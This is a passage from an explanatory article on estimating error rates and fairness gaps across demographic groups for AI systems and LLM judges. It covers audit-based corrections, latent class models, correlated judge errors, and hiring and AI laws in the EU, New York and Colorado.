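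The developer also decides what counts as biased. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 500 prompts and scored the answers against its Model Spec, the company's own rules for how its models should behave. The two companies' scores therefore measure different things, though both companies call them political bias.

### Should everyone get the same answer?

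Answers should sometimes differ between groups. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug that can harm a fetus should warn a woman who could become pregnant, but has no reason to give a man the same warning about himself. In paired tests, however, any difference between groups usually counts as a fault, or at least as a warning sign.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness research has neglected cases where groups should be treated differently. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 were built on the assumption that groups should be treated identically. They blame this assumption for some well-known failures, such as Google's Gemini generating images of racially diverse Nazis. They also report that Claude wrongly said the US military has the same fitness requirements for men and women.

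They built eight sets of multiple-choice questions, each with 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 where it doesn't. In one question, a shop bans headwear, and the model has to choose which item the shop could forbid a job applicant to wear. The right answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion.

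Two measures summarise the results. Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct picks divided by the total of correct picks and wrong distinctions, which are cases where the model wrongly singles out a group in the second 1,000 questions. A model with 600 correct picks and 200 wrong distinctions scores 60% on difference awareness and 600/800 = 75% on contextual awareness. A model that always distinguishes between groups, and always picks the right one when there is one, scores 100% and 50%.

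GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 95% on older tests, including BBQ, but seldom exceeded 75% on tests of difference awareness (treating groups differently when appropriate) and contextual awareness (doing so only when appropriate). More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation but, when told to be fair, said that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to make distinctions where they shouldn't.

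Of the eight question sets, four concern facts and four concern values, where the right answer is open to dispute. One values question asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans as management analysts, and the scoring counts "Black Americans" as correct. Someone who believes employers should ignore race would choose "no additional effort" and be marked wrong. Wang and colleagues accept that people may hold other values, and advise evaluators to choose the question sets that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight. They also acknowledge that recent US law has moved towards ignoring race, and that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is discrimination.

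Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, accept the goal but dispute the explanation for the low scores. They suggest that models can identify relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. To test this, they had models first assess whether the situation justified different treatment, then answer the question. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 pairings of ten models with the four question sets about values.

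That result supports their explanation, but when the researchers supplied the correct answer to the first step, some models' final answers got no better or even got worse. The test also uses multiple-choice questions, and Wang and colleagues warn that performance on these may not carry over to other uses, such as writing a recommendation letter.

Even people who want chatbots to adapt to their users can object to adapting answers based on names. Eloundou and colleagues found generally low rates of racial stereotyping, except in restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. If a user says she keeps halal, that is a reason to change the suggestions, but being called Fatima isn't, because her name doesn't reveal what she eats.

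Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for systems with so many uses, but that one can specify what developers and the organisations using their models should do. One such step would be to decide which differences are justified before running a paired test. Suppose doctors review 200 medical questions and conclude that the advice should depend on the patient's sex in 40 of them. The chatbot changes its advice appropriately in 30 of those 40, but also changes it in 16 of the other 160. It has missed 25% of the justified differences and made unjustified ones in 10% of the remaining questions. A test that treated every difference as bias would have counted all 46 changes as errors, including the 30 appropriate ones, and would not have counted the 10 questions where the advice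 should have changed but didn't.

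## Can error rates by group be estimated with few or no true labels?

Doctors can check a few hundred of a chatbot's answers, but not the many thousands it gives to each group of users. An LLM judge can rate all of them cheaply, but some of its ratings will be wrong. Some statistical methods combine a few trusted labels with many cheap ones, and others use no trusted labels. All of these methods need assumptions, and one of the best-known methods assumes there is no difference between groups, which is what an evaluator wants to measure.

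### Correcting a cheap judge with a small audit

Suppose an LLM judge rates 5,000 of a chatbot's answers to one group of users and flags 12% of them as harmful. People then rate a random sample of 200 answers. In that sample they flag 9% and the judge flags 13%, so the judge flags 4 percentage points too many. Prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, applies that correction to the judge's overall rate:

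estimate = judge's rate on all cases + (people's rate − judge's rate) on audited cases = 12% + (9% − 13%) = 8%.

Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator. The judge doesn't have to be accurate, because the audit measures its errors, but the audited answers must come from the same population as the rest, so auditing only the answers the judge flagged won't work.

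The standard error is

√(σ²*d* / *n* + σ²*j* / *N*),

where *n* is the number of audited cases, *N* is the number that only the judge rated, σ²*d* is the variance of the difference between the judge's rating and people's, and σ²*j* is the variance of the judge's ratings. When *N* is large the second term almost disappears, so precision depends mainly on how often the judge and the people disagree. Suppose the 200 audited answers look like this.

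| | People flag | People don't flag |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 14 | 12 |
| Judge doesn't flag | 4 | 170 |

The estimate of 8% then has a margin of error of 4.0 points. People's ratings alone would have given 9% with the same margin, so the judge's 5,000 ratings added no precision. The judge disagrees with people on 16 answers, almost as many as the 18 that people flagged.

A less accurate judge would have made the interval wider than if the evaluator had ignored it. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

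estimate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on all cases − judge's rate on audited cases).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's ratings. The best weight here is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 8.5% with a margin of 3.2 points. Getting that margin from human ratings alone would take about 310 audited answers, so using the judge saves about 110 human ratings.

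### One correction for two groups

Call these users group A, and suppose the same judge flags 18% of the answers to group B. In an audit of 200 of those answers, people flag 9% and the judge flags 19%. The original method then gives an estimate of 18% − 10% = 8%, the same as for group A. The judge's flag rates differ between the groups because it is harsher on answers to group B, perhaps from misreading a dialect.

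Because audits are expensive, an evaluator might audit only group A, or audit a mixture of answers and apply the average correction to every group.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's ratings, uncorrected | 12% | 18% | 6 points |
| Each group corrected with its own audit | 8% | 8% | none |
| Both corrected with group A's audit | 8% | 14% | 6 points |
| Both corrected with the average of the two audits | 5% | 11% | 6 points |

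Subtracting the same number from both groups' error rates doesn't change the gap between them, so a shared correction leaves all of the judge's bias in the comparison. Auditing each group separately removes that bias, but the gap is estimated less precisely than either group's rate. If each rate has a margin of error of 3.2 points, the gap has a margin of about 4.5 points.

Another common correction can make the gap worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the audit to estimate the judge's own false positive and false negative rates, and then calculates

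true rate = (judge's rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

In group A's audit, the judge's false positive rate is 12/182, or 6.6%, and its false negative rate is 4/18, or 22%, so the denominator is 0.71. If the judge had these error rates in both groups, its raw ratings would shrink any true gap to 71% of its size, and dividing by 0.71 would recover the true gap. But here the judge's error rates differ between the groups, and that difference produces the entire 6-point gap. Correcting both groups with group A's rates gives 7.6% and 16.0%, which widens the false gap to 8.4 points.

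*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail with real data. It compares two language models rather than two groups of people, but the algebra is the same. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Two LLM judges, both much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's, gave these estimates of the difference.

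| Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Judge's ratings, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate corrections, with the PPI++ weight | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and its confidence intervals were far from zero. Separate corrections at least got the direction of the difference right, but they overstated its size, and most of their intervals missed the true value.

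Fiedler recommends estimating 1 − FPR − FNR separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing a correction, but a small one does not show that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero with both judges, yet the shared correction still made Gemma 3 look worse by 8.9 and 5.7 points when the models were almost exactly equal. An evaluator comparing demographic groups should therefore audit each group separately.

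### Using the system's own scores

False positive and false negative rates need more labels than a simple rate of harmful answers, because each is calculated from only some of the cases. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) gives an example in which the smaller group makes up 20% of the data, 20% of each group is truly positive, and the system detects 95% of the positives in one group and 90% in the other. To have a 95% chance of estimating that 5-point gap to within 1 point, an evaluator would need at least 96,000 labelled cases.

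One method gets more out of a few labels by also using the system's own scores, which are available for everyone. Suppose a system scores 1,000 people in a group and flags 100. If 70% of the flagged people and 10% of the others are truly positive, the evaluator can estimate the group's error rates without knowing which individuals are positive. The evaluator would expect 30 false positives and 810 true negatives, a false positive rate of 3.6%. The system would also miss 90 of 160 positives, a false negative rate of 56%.

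It does require the right probabilities, and a system's scores often overstate or understate them. Ji and colleagues use the labelled cases to learn a curve for each group that converts a score *s* into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−*c* − *a* log *s* + *b* log(1 − *s*))).

If *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* is 0, the curve leaves the scores unchanged. Each group has its own *a*, *b* and *c*, but the method assumes that the groups' values come from a common distribution, so data from the other groups help estimate a small group's values. It also assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, and that a curve of this shape fits.

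The researchers tested the method on six fully labeled datasets. They hid most of the labels, estimated the gap between groups, and compared the estimate with the gap in the full test set. The table gives the average error for one type of system, a small neural network.

| Gap being estimated | Labels | Labels alone: average error | With unlabelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by race, COMPAS | 10 | 31.5 points | 4.2 points |
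| Accuracy by gender, census incomes | 10 | 19.7 | 5.1 |
| False negative rate by gender, COMPAS | 200 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| False negative rate by gender, German credit | 200 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The improvement is usually large. The German credit data are an exception because the test set had only 334 people, so 200 labels already covered most of it. But an error of 4 or 5 points is small only compared with the error from using 10 labels alone. If the true gap were 4 points, always answering "no gap" would be about as accurate.

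Ji and colleagues also found that their intervals became overconfident as the number of labels grew, probably because the curve had the wrong shape. If the curve is wrong, more data narrows the interval around the wrong value. The error for the small group matters most in practice. In the example above, if 5% of the unflagged people were positive instead of 10%, the false negative rate would be 39% instead of 56%.

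### A method that survives a wrong curve

Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, also predict the missing labels, but their method does not depend on the curve's shape. It is semi-supervised, meaning that it uses labelled and unlabelled cases together. For each group, they fit a flexible model that predicts the true label from the system's score, whether the system flagged the person, and other recorded facts such as age or type of insurance.

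Including the flag is the important step because it forces the predictions for the labelled cases to add up to the right number of positives, separately for flagged and unflagged people. False positive and false negative rates depend only on those two totals and on how many people the system flagged. With enough labels, the predictions for individuals can therefore be wrong without biasing the rates.

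The two researchers compared their method with Ji and colleagues' older one in simulations with 400 labelled cases and about 20,000 unlabelled ones. When the scores worked equally well for everyone, both methods were accurate, and the older one was more precise. When the scores worked differently across groups and across a further characteristic, the older method substantially underestimated the gap in detection rates. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time, and less than 40% of the time with 1,000 labels. The new method's intervals still contained the true gap close to 95% of the time.

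Gao and Gronsbell then audited a model for detecting depression in hospital discharge summaries. They had labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. Compared with using the labels alone, their method cut the variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%. That makes the intervals about a quarter narrower, as if the hospital had labelled roughly 670 more patients. Labelling one summary can take up to ten minutes, so labelling that many could take an expert more than 100 hours. The audit found no statistically significant gap, but there is no full set of labels to check that result against.

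The method assumes that the labelled patients are a random sample, and it needs enough of them in every group. In a simulation with only 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, the intervals contained the true gap less often than they should have. If only a few members of a minority group have labels, adding thousands of unlabelled members can't make up for it.

### Estimating error rates with no labels at all

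If several doctors examine the same patients, the pattern of their disagreements is evidence about who makes mistakes. A doctor who often disagrees with colleagues who agree with each other is probably less accurate. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, turned this idea into a method for estimating each observer's error rates when nobody knows the right answers.

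The calculation can start by treating the majority's answer as the truth and counting how often each doctor disagrees with it. It then recalculates how likely each patient is to have the condition, giving more weight to doctors who seem reliable, and uses those probabilities to update the doctors' error rates. These two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this a latent class model because it sorts patients into classes that nobody has observed. Researchers now apply the same model to panels of LLM judges.

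Such a model can have a single answer only if the data provide at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two tests have four possible pairs of results: both positive, only the first positive, only the second positive, and both negative. The four shares add up to 100%, so they provide three independent numbers. There are five unknowns, the base rate and two error rates for each test, so the model has no single answer no matter how much data is collected.

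| Design | Numbers observed | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one group | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two groups, separate error rates | 6 | 10 |
| Two tests, two groups, the same error rates in both | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one group | 7 | 7 |
| Three tests, two groups, separate error rates | 14 | 14 |

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, used the design in the third row. They assumed that each test has the same error rates in both groups, that the base rates differ, and that the two tests make their mistakes independently. Among sick people, for example, the second test must be no more likely to miss those the first test missed than those it caught. A second solution, with the sick and the healthy swapped, fits the data equally well, so the evaluator also has to assume that the tests are better than chance.

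Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated base rates of 2.7% in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium, and false negative rates of 3.4% and 3.1% for the two tests. The false negative rates agreed well with the 3.0% and 3.3% found among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed. But those patients came from the same sanatorium study, so the comparison doesn't test whether the skin tests work equally well in the school district. The method also needs the tests to make independent mistakes, which makes two skin tests an odd choice. Hui and Walter's own example of suitable tests was an X-ray and a blood test.

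### The assumption that removes the answer

Hui and Walter suggested that the two groups could be males and females, or different age groups. Their method assumes that the test has the same error rates in both groups. It can therefore estimate a test's accuracy when there is already reason to believe the test is equally accurate for both sexes, but it can't be used to find out whether the error rates differ.

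Suppose a welfare agency runs 1,000 claims from each of two groups through a fraud model and a separate document check. 20% of the claims in group A and 40% in group B are fraudulent, and the fraud model wrongly flags honest people twice as often in group B as in group A. The model and the check make mistakes independently of each other.

| Per 1,000 claims | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 136 | 268 |
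| Only the fraud model flags | 104 | 172 |
| Only the document check flags | 104 | 112 |
| Neither flags | 656 | 448 |

An analyst who sees only these counts and uses Hui and Walter's method will get the last column below.

| | Truth, group A | Truth, group B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are fraudulent | 20% | 40% | 26% in A, 53% in B |
| Fraud model: false positive rate | 10% | 20% | 4% in both |
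| Fraud model: false negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% in both |
| Document check: false positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% in both |
| Document check: false negative rate | 20% | 20% | 37% in both |

The estimates do not show the unequal treatment of honest people. Instead, they overstate the rate of fraud, especially in group B, and understate the accuracy of the document check. The fraud model's estimated false positive rate is lower than its true rate in either group. These wrong estimates reproduce all eight counts exactly, so the error cannot be detected from the data. A third group would provide nine numbers for seven unknowns, and a poor fit could then show that some assumption was false, though not which one.

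LLM judges raise the same problem. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a judge marks answers right or wrong, is better than chance and errs at the same rate for every model, its ratings alone are enough to rank the models but not to find their true accuracy. If the judge uses three or more grades, even the ranking can be impossible to recover from unlimited data without further assumptions. For demographic groups, this means that if a judge flags 12% of the answers to one group and 18% of the answers to another, an evaluator can conclude that the second group gets worse answers only if the judge errs at the same rate for both.

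### Three tests

A third test removes the need to assume equal error rates. Three tests together provide seven numbers for seven unknowns in each group, so an analyst can study each group separately. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* used three tests in this way on a single group of patients in Nairobi.

To see how this works, let *p* be the base rate and *J* a test's accuracy, defined as 1 − FPR − FNR. If tests 1 and 2 make independent mistakes, then

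share positive on both − (share positive on 1 × share positive on 2) = *p*(1 − *p*) × *J*₁ × *J*₂.

The left side measures how much more often the two tests are both positive than they would be by chance. Three tests form three pairs, and comparing the pairs shows which tests are more accurate. For example, if test 1 agrees with test 3 more than test 2 does, test 1 is the more accurate of the two. The share of cases in which all three tests are positive is the last number needed to find *p*.

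The estimates now depend on the judges' errors being independent, because any extra agreement counts as evidence of accuracy in the model. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers to a group are harmful, and three LLM judges each have a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. Judges 1 and 2 run on the same LLM and always give the same rating. Judge 3's errors are independent of theirs.

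| | Truth | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are harmful | 20% | 24% |
| Judges 1 and 2: false positive rate | 10% | 0% |
| Judges 1 and 2: false negative rate | 20% | 0% |
| Judge 3: false positive rate | 10% | 14% |
| Judge 3: false negative rate | 20% | 43% |

Judges 1 and 2 look perfect because they always agree with each other, and the estimates attribute every disagreement to an error by the independent judge. Suppose that in a second group the three judges have the same error rates but all make their mistakes independently. The estimates for that group will be correct, so judges 1 and 2 will appear perfect for one group and flawed for the other, although they are equally accurate for both.

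### How often LLM judges share mistakes

Real judges don't always agree, but they share many more mistakes than independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) ran nine LLM judges on 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independence would have predicted fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

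effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

For these nine judges the result is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, about 2.6 here.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analyst ignored the shared errors.

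Unanimous agreement among judges does not show that they are right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a common measure of disagreement is zero whenever all the judges agree, whether they are all right or all wrong.

The reasons medical tests make the same mistakes are easier to identify. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests may measure the same substance in the blood or all miss mild cases. An analyst who knows the reason can add terms to the model for the shared errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* evaluated four tests for a disease of sheep and goats, and added such terms for two antibody tests that measure the same biological process.

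Each extra term adds another unknown, though. Three tests provide only enough numbers to estimate the original unknowns, so they leave no room for extra terms. Four tests provide 15 numbers for 9 unknowns, which leaves room for at most 6 extra terms. But there are six pairs of tests, and each pair could share mistakes about both sick and healthy cases, which makes 12 possible terms. The analyst has to choose among them, and Asselineau, Perez and colleagues (2016) warn in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that different choices can give inconsistent estimates of accuracy.

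Latent class models can still be useful despite these problems. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but they were still much better than those from treating one imperfect test as the truth. The models need a lot of data, though. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which planned a trial of a test for tuberculosis in cattle, calculated that estimating a detection rate of 70% to within about 5 points would take 50,000 samples, compared with about 320 if the animals were already known to be infected.

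### What the estimates are estimates of

A correction based on an audit aligns the judge's ratings with the auditors' ratings. If the auditors wrongly flag harmless answers in one dialect, the corrected rate will include those mistakes, and its confidence interval will be narrower than before. If the auditors disagree with each other, the error rate is undefined until the evaluator decides whose ratings to use.

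A latent class model is fitted without trusted labels. It divides the cases in whatever way best explains why the tests agree, which may not be the division the evaluator cares about. Suppose three lie detectors all respond to nervousness. Each flags 90% of nervous people and 10% of calm ones, and their mistakes in detecting nervousness are independent. They are used on two groups of travellers, all of whom are telling the truth. In group A, 10% are nervous. In group B, 30% are, perhaps because travellers in that group expect the guards to disbelieve them.

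| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent class estimate: share of "liars" | 10% | 30% |
| Latent class estimate: false positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| True share of liars | 0% | 0% |
| True false positive rate | 18% | 34% |

The model fits perfectly and estimates that the detectors are equally accurate for both groups, but honest people in group B are almost twice as likely to be flagged as those in group A. More travellers or more detectors of the same kind would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Unless the evaluator can add some cases with a known answer, such as honest actors, or has a good argument that the class is the right one, they can only report worst-case bounds.

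## What do laws and standards ask for, and what should a report state?

Evaluators who lack true labels get little help from the law. The EU's AI Act requires reporting accuracy by group but doesn't specify how to measure it. New York City requires only selection rates for hiring tools, and Colorado's new law requires neither.

| Rule | What it asks for by group | Needs ground truth? | If true labels are missing |
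|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Accuracy of high-risk systems | Yes | Developers must identify gaps in their data, but the Act offers no substitute measure |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection rates of hiring tools | No | Makes no difference |
| US federal hiring guidelines of 1978 | Selection rates, then evidence that the test suits the job | Sometimes, for the second step | Employers can show that the test resembles the work |
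| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | No rates | No | No provision |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | Error rates of biometric systems | Yes | Its measures assume that testers know who is who |

### Group accuracy in the EU

The AI Act treats systems used in areas such as hiring, credit, welfare and border control as high-risk. Its 2024 text requires developers to document "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons". The instructions for buyers must also cover performance for particular groups "when appropriate". The Act doesn't say which groups to compare or which measure to use, so a developer might report only each group's overall accuracy, which for COMPAS hid the gap in false positives between groups.

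The high-risk list includes polygraphs and similar tools for border and asylum officials, so the Act calls for accuracy figures by group for tools like iBorderCtrl's lie detector, even though nobody has measured these on real travellers. The Act also requires developers to state what their data are supposed to measure, so the maker of a tool like COMPAS should have to acknowledge that it uses arrests as a proxy for crimes. But most of this documentation goes to regulators, not the public.

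None of these duties applies yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. This was partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real and says they mainly gave the EU more time.

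### New York's impact ratio

Since July 2023, New York employers have needed a yearly independent audit of any automated tool that substantially helps them choose whom to hire or promote. The City of New York requires the auditor to calculate selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then compare them:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate.

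In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. The city sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies with this law if it publishes the figure.

*10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) explains that the published summary must also describe the data and give the number of candidates. Those counts help catch mistakes, including one in the city's worked example. Its table by race has 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, for an impact ratio of 0.97. Its table by race and sex has 395 Hispanic applicants and 172 selections, which would make the ratio 0.84. The first table has only 13 more applicants than the second, which can't account for its 32 additional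 selections.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. In the city's example, two groups have the highest rate, 75%, and one of them consists of only four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth man had too, the impact ratio for white men would have dropped from 0.47 to about 0.35. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%. The rule doesn't require confidence intervals.

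### What the ratio can miss

Two groups can have equal selection rates when the tool is much worse at recognising good candidates in one of them.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would do the job well | 300 | 300 |
| Selected | 200 | 200 |
| Selected and would do the job well | 180 | 100 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False negative rate | 120 / 300 = 40% | 200 / 300 = 67% |

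An employer can't calculate the last row, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, so the city's choice of selection rates is at least practical.

Impact ratios based on the share of each group scoring above the median can also miss a disparity when employers interview only the top scorers. Suppose 200 applicants come from two groups of 100, and half of each group scores above the median, so both impact ratios are 1.00. If the top 20 applicants include 16 from one group and 4 from the other, the interview rates are 16% and 4%, a ratio of 0.25.

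Pooling data from several employers can also hide a gap. CIO Dive reports that auditors may combine data this way, and that an employer may rely on the resulting audit if the employer contributed its own records. Suppose one firm's tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another's selects 400 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. The combined rate is 40% for both sexes, even though the first firm's tool selects women at half the rate of men.

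The audit counts people who don't give their race or sex but leaves them out of the ratios. The city's example has 250 of them. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white ones, so the ratio of their selection rates was 0.84. If 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the white rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often have this effect in real audits.

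### Few audits, little enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer and found 116 audits, but for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In an earlier set of 13 reports, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results have more reason not to publish them.

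In December 2025, state auditors called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17. The agency accepted most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

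The agency has since become more aggressive in general, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no change to the audit rule among its planned consumer protection rules, so better enforcement would produce more audits with the same gaps.

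### Federal guidelines and Colorado

New York's calculation follows federal guidelines from 1978, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence that a test disadvantages a group, which is called adverse impact. The federal agency for workplace discrimination has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

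Unlike New York, the guidelines also required an employer whose test had an adverse impact to show that the test suited the job, for example by comparing scores with later job performance. Such a study usually covers only people the employer hired, so its labels are selective. An employer without performance records could show that the test was a sample of the work, such as a typing test for typists. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects, but the order didn't change the statute that lets applicants sue.

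Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, and made developers disclose known discrimination risks, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. Under the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, developers must describe a tool's known limitations. Companies that use the tool must explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. The new law does not require anyone to calculate error rates or selection rates by group.

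These reviews could still produce some labels, because the reviewer has to look at the evidence and can't simply accept the tool's output. But only people who receive an unfavourable decision and ask for a review will get one, so comparing reversal rates between groups would have the same problem as comparing asylum appeals.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date in late November.

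### The biometric standard

ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers systems such as face and fingerprint recognition. It can call for error rates because testers usually know each person's identity. In *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, Vemury and Howard (2022) described a draft that kept differences in false positives separate from differences in false negatives and dropped measures combining the two. The drafters had not yet decided how to handle groups with no errors.

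The two researchers also recommended considering fairness together with accuracy. They started with 127 face recognition algorithms and discarded every one that another algorithm beat on one measure and at least matched on the other, which left only 9.

### A specimen report

None of the rules in the table is enough to produce a full report for a system with incomplete labels. The example report below is for an imaginary city that uses a model to choose which housing benefit claims to investigate.

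| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claims | All 53,000 claims from one year, scored by the same version of the model |
| Threshold | 70 out of 100 for everyone, the lowest score at which investigators could handle all the flagged claims |
| Source of the label | An investigator's finding that the city paid too much. This includes honest mistakes |
| Who was checked | All 3,240 flagged claims, plus a random 1,000 unflagged claims from each group |
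| Quality of the label | A second investigator repeated 200 checks without seeing the first result, and disagreed on 14 |
| Groups | Country of birth, from the claim form. The 3,000 people who left it blank are not in the rates |
| Assumptions | Investigators completed every random check and judged both groups equally accurately |
| Unknown | How many overpayments investigators overlooked, how many were deliberate, and how many the model missed among people who left their birthplace blank |

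The results come with 95% intervals, which cover only the chance involved in choosing the random checks.

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 2,000 (5%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Flagged and overpaid | 800 (40% of flags) | 350 (35% of flags) |
| Flagged and not overpaid | 1,200 | 650 |
| Overpaid, among random checks | 30 of 1,000 | 36 of 1,000 |
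| Estimated overpayments missed | 1,140 (800 to 1,620) | 324 (235 to 445) |
| False positive rate | 3.2% (3.1% to 3.2%) | 7.0% (6.9% to 7.1%) |
| False negative rate | 59% (50% to 67%) | 48% (40% to 56%) |

The 1,140 missed overpayments come from applying the random checks' rate of 3% to all 38,000 unflagged claims by people born in the country.

Among people who were not overpaid, those born abroad were more than twice as likely to be flagged as those born in the country. The report should also say what could overturn this finding. The two false positive rates would be equal if 368 of the 650 people born abroad whom investigators cleared had been overpaid, and investigators had made no such mistakes about people born in the country. Investigators also cleared 150 flagged people who had left their birthplace blank. Even if all 150 were born in the country and every unflagged person who left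 it blank was born abroad, the rate would still be higher for people born abroad, at about 5.4% compared with 3.5%.

The false negative rates differ by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The report should therefore state that the city doesn't know which group's overpayments the model misses more often.

If the city had done no random checks, it should mark the false negative rates "unknown", but it could still give a range for the false positive rates. If at most 10% of unflagged claims were overpaid, the false positive rates would be 3.1% to 3.4% for people born in the country and 6.7% to 7.4% for people born abroad.

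### The case against long reports

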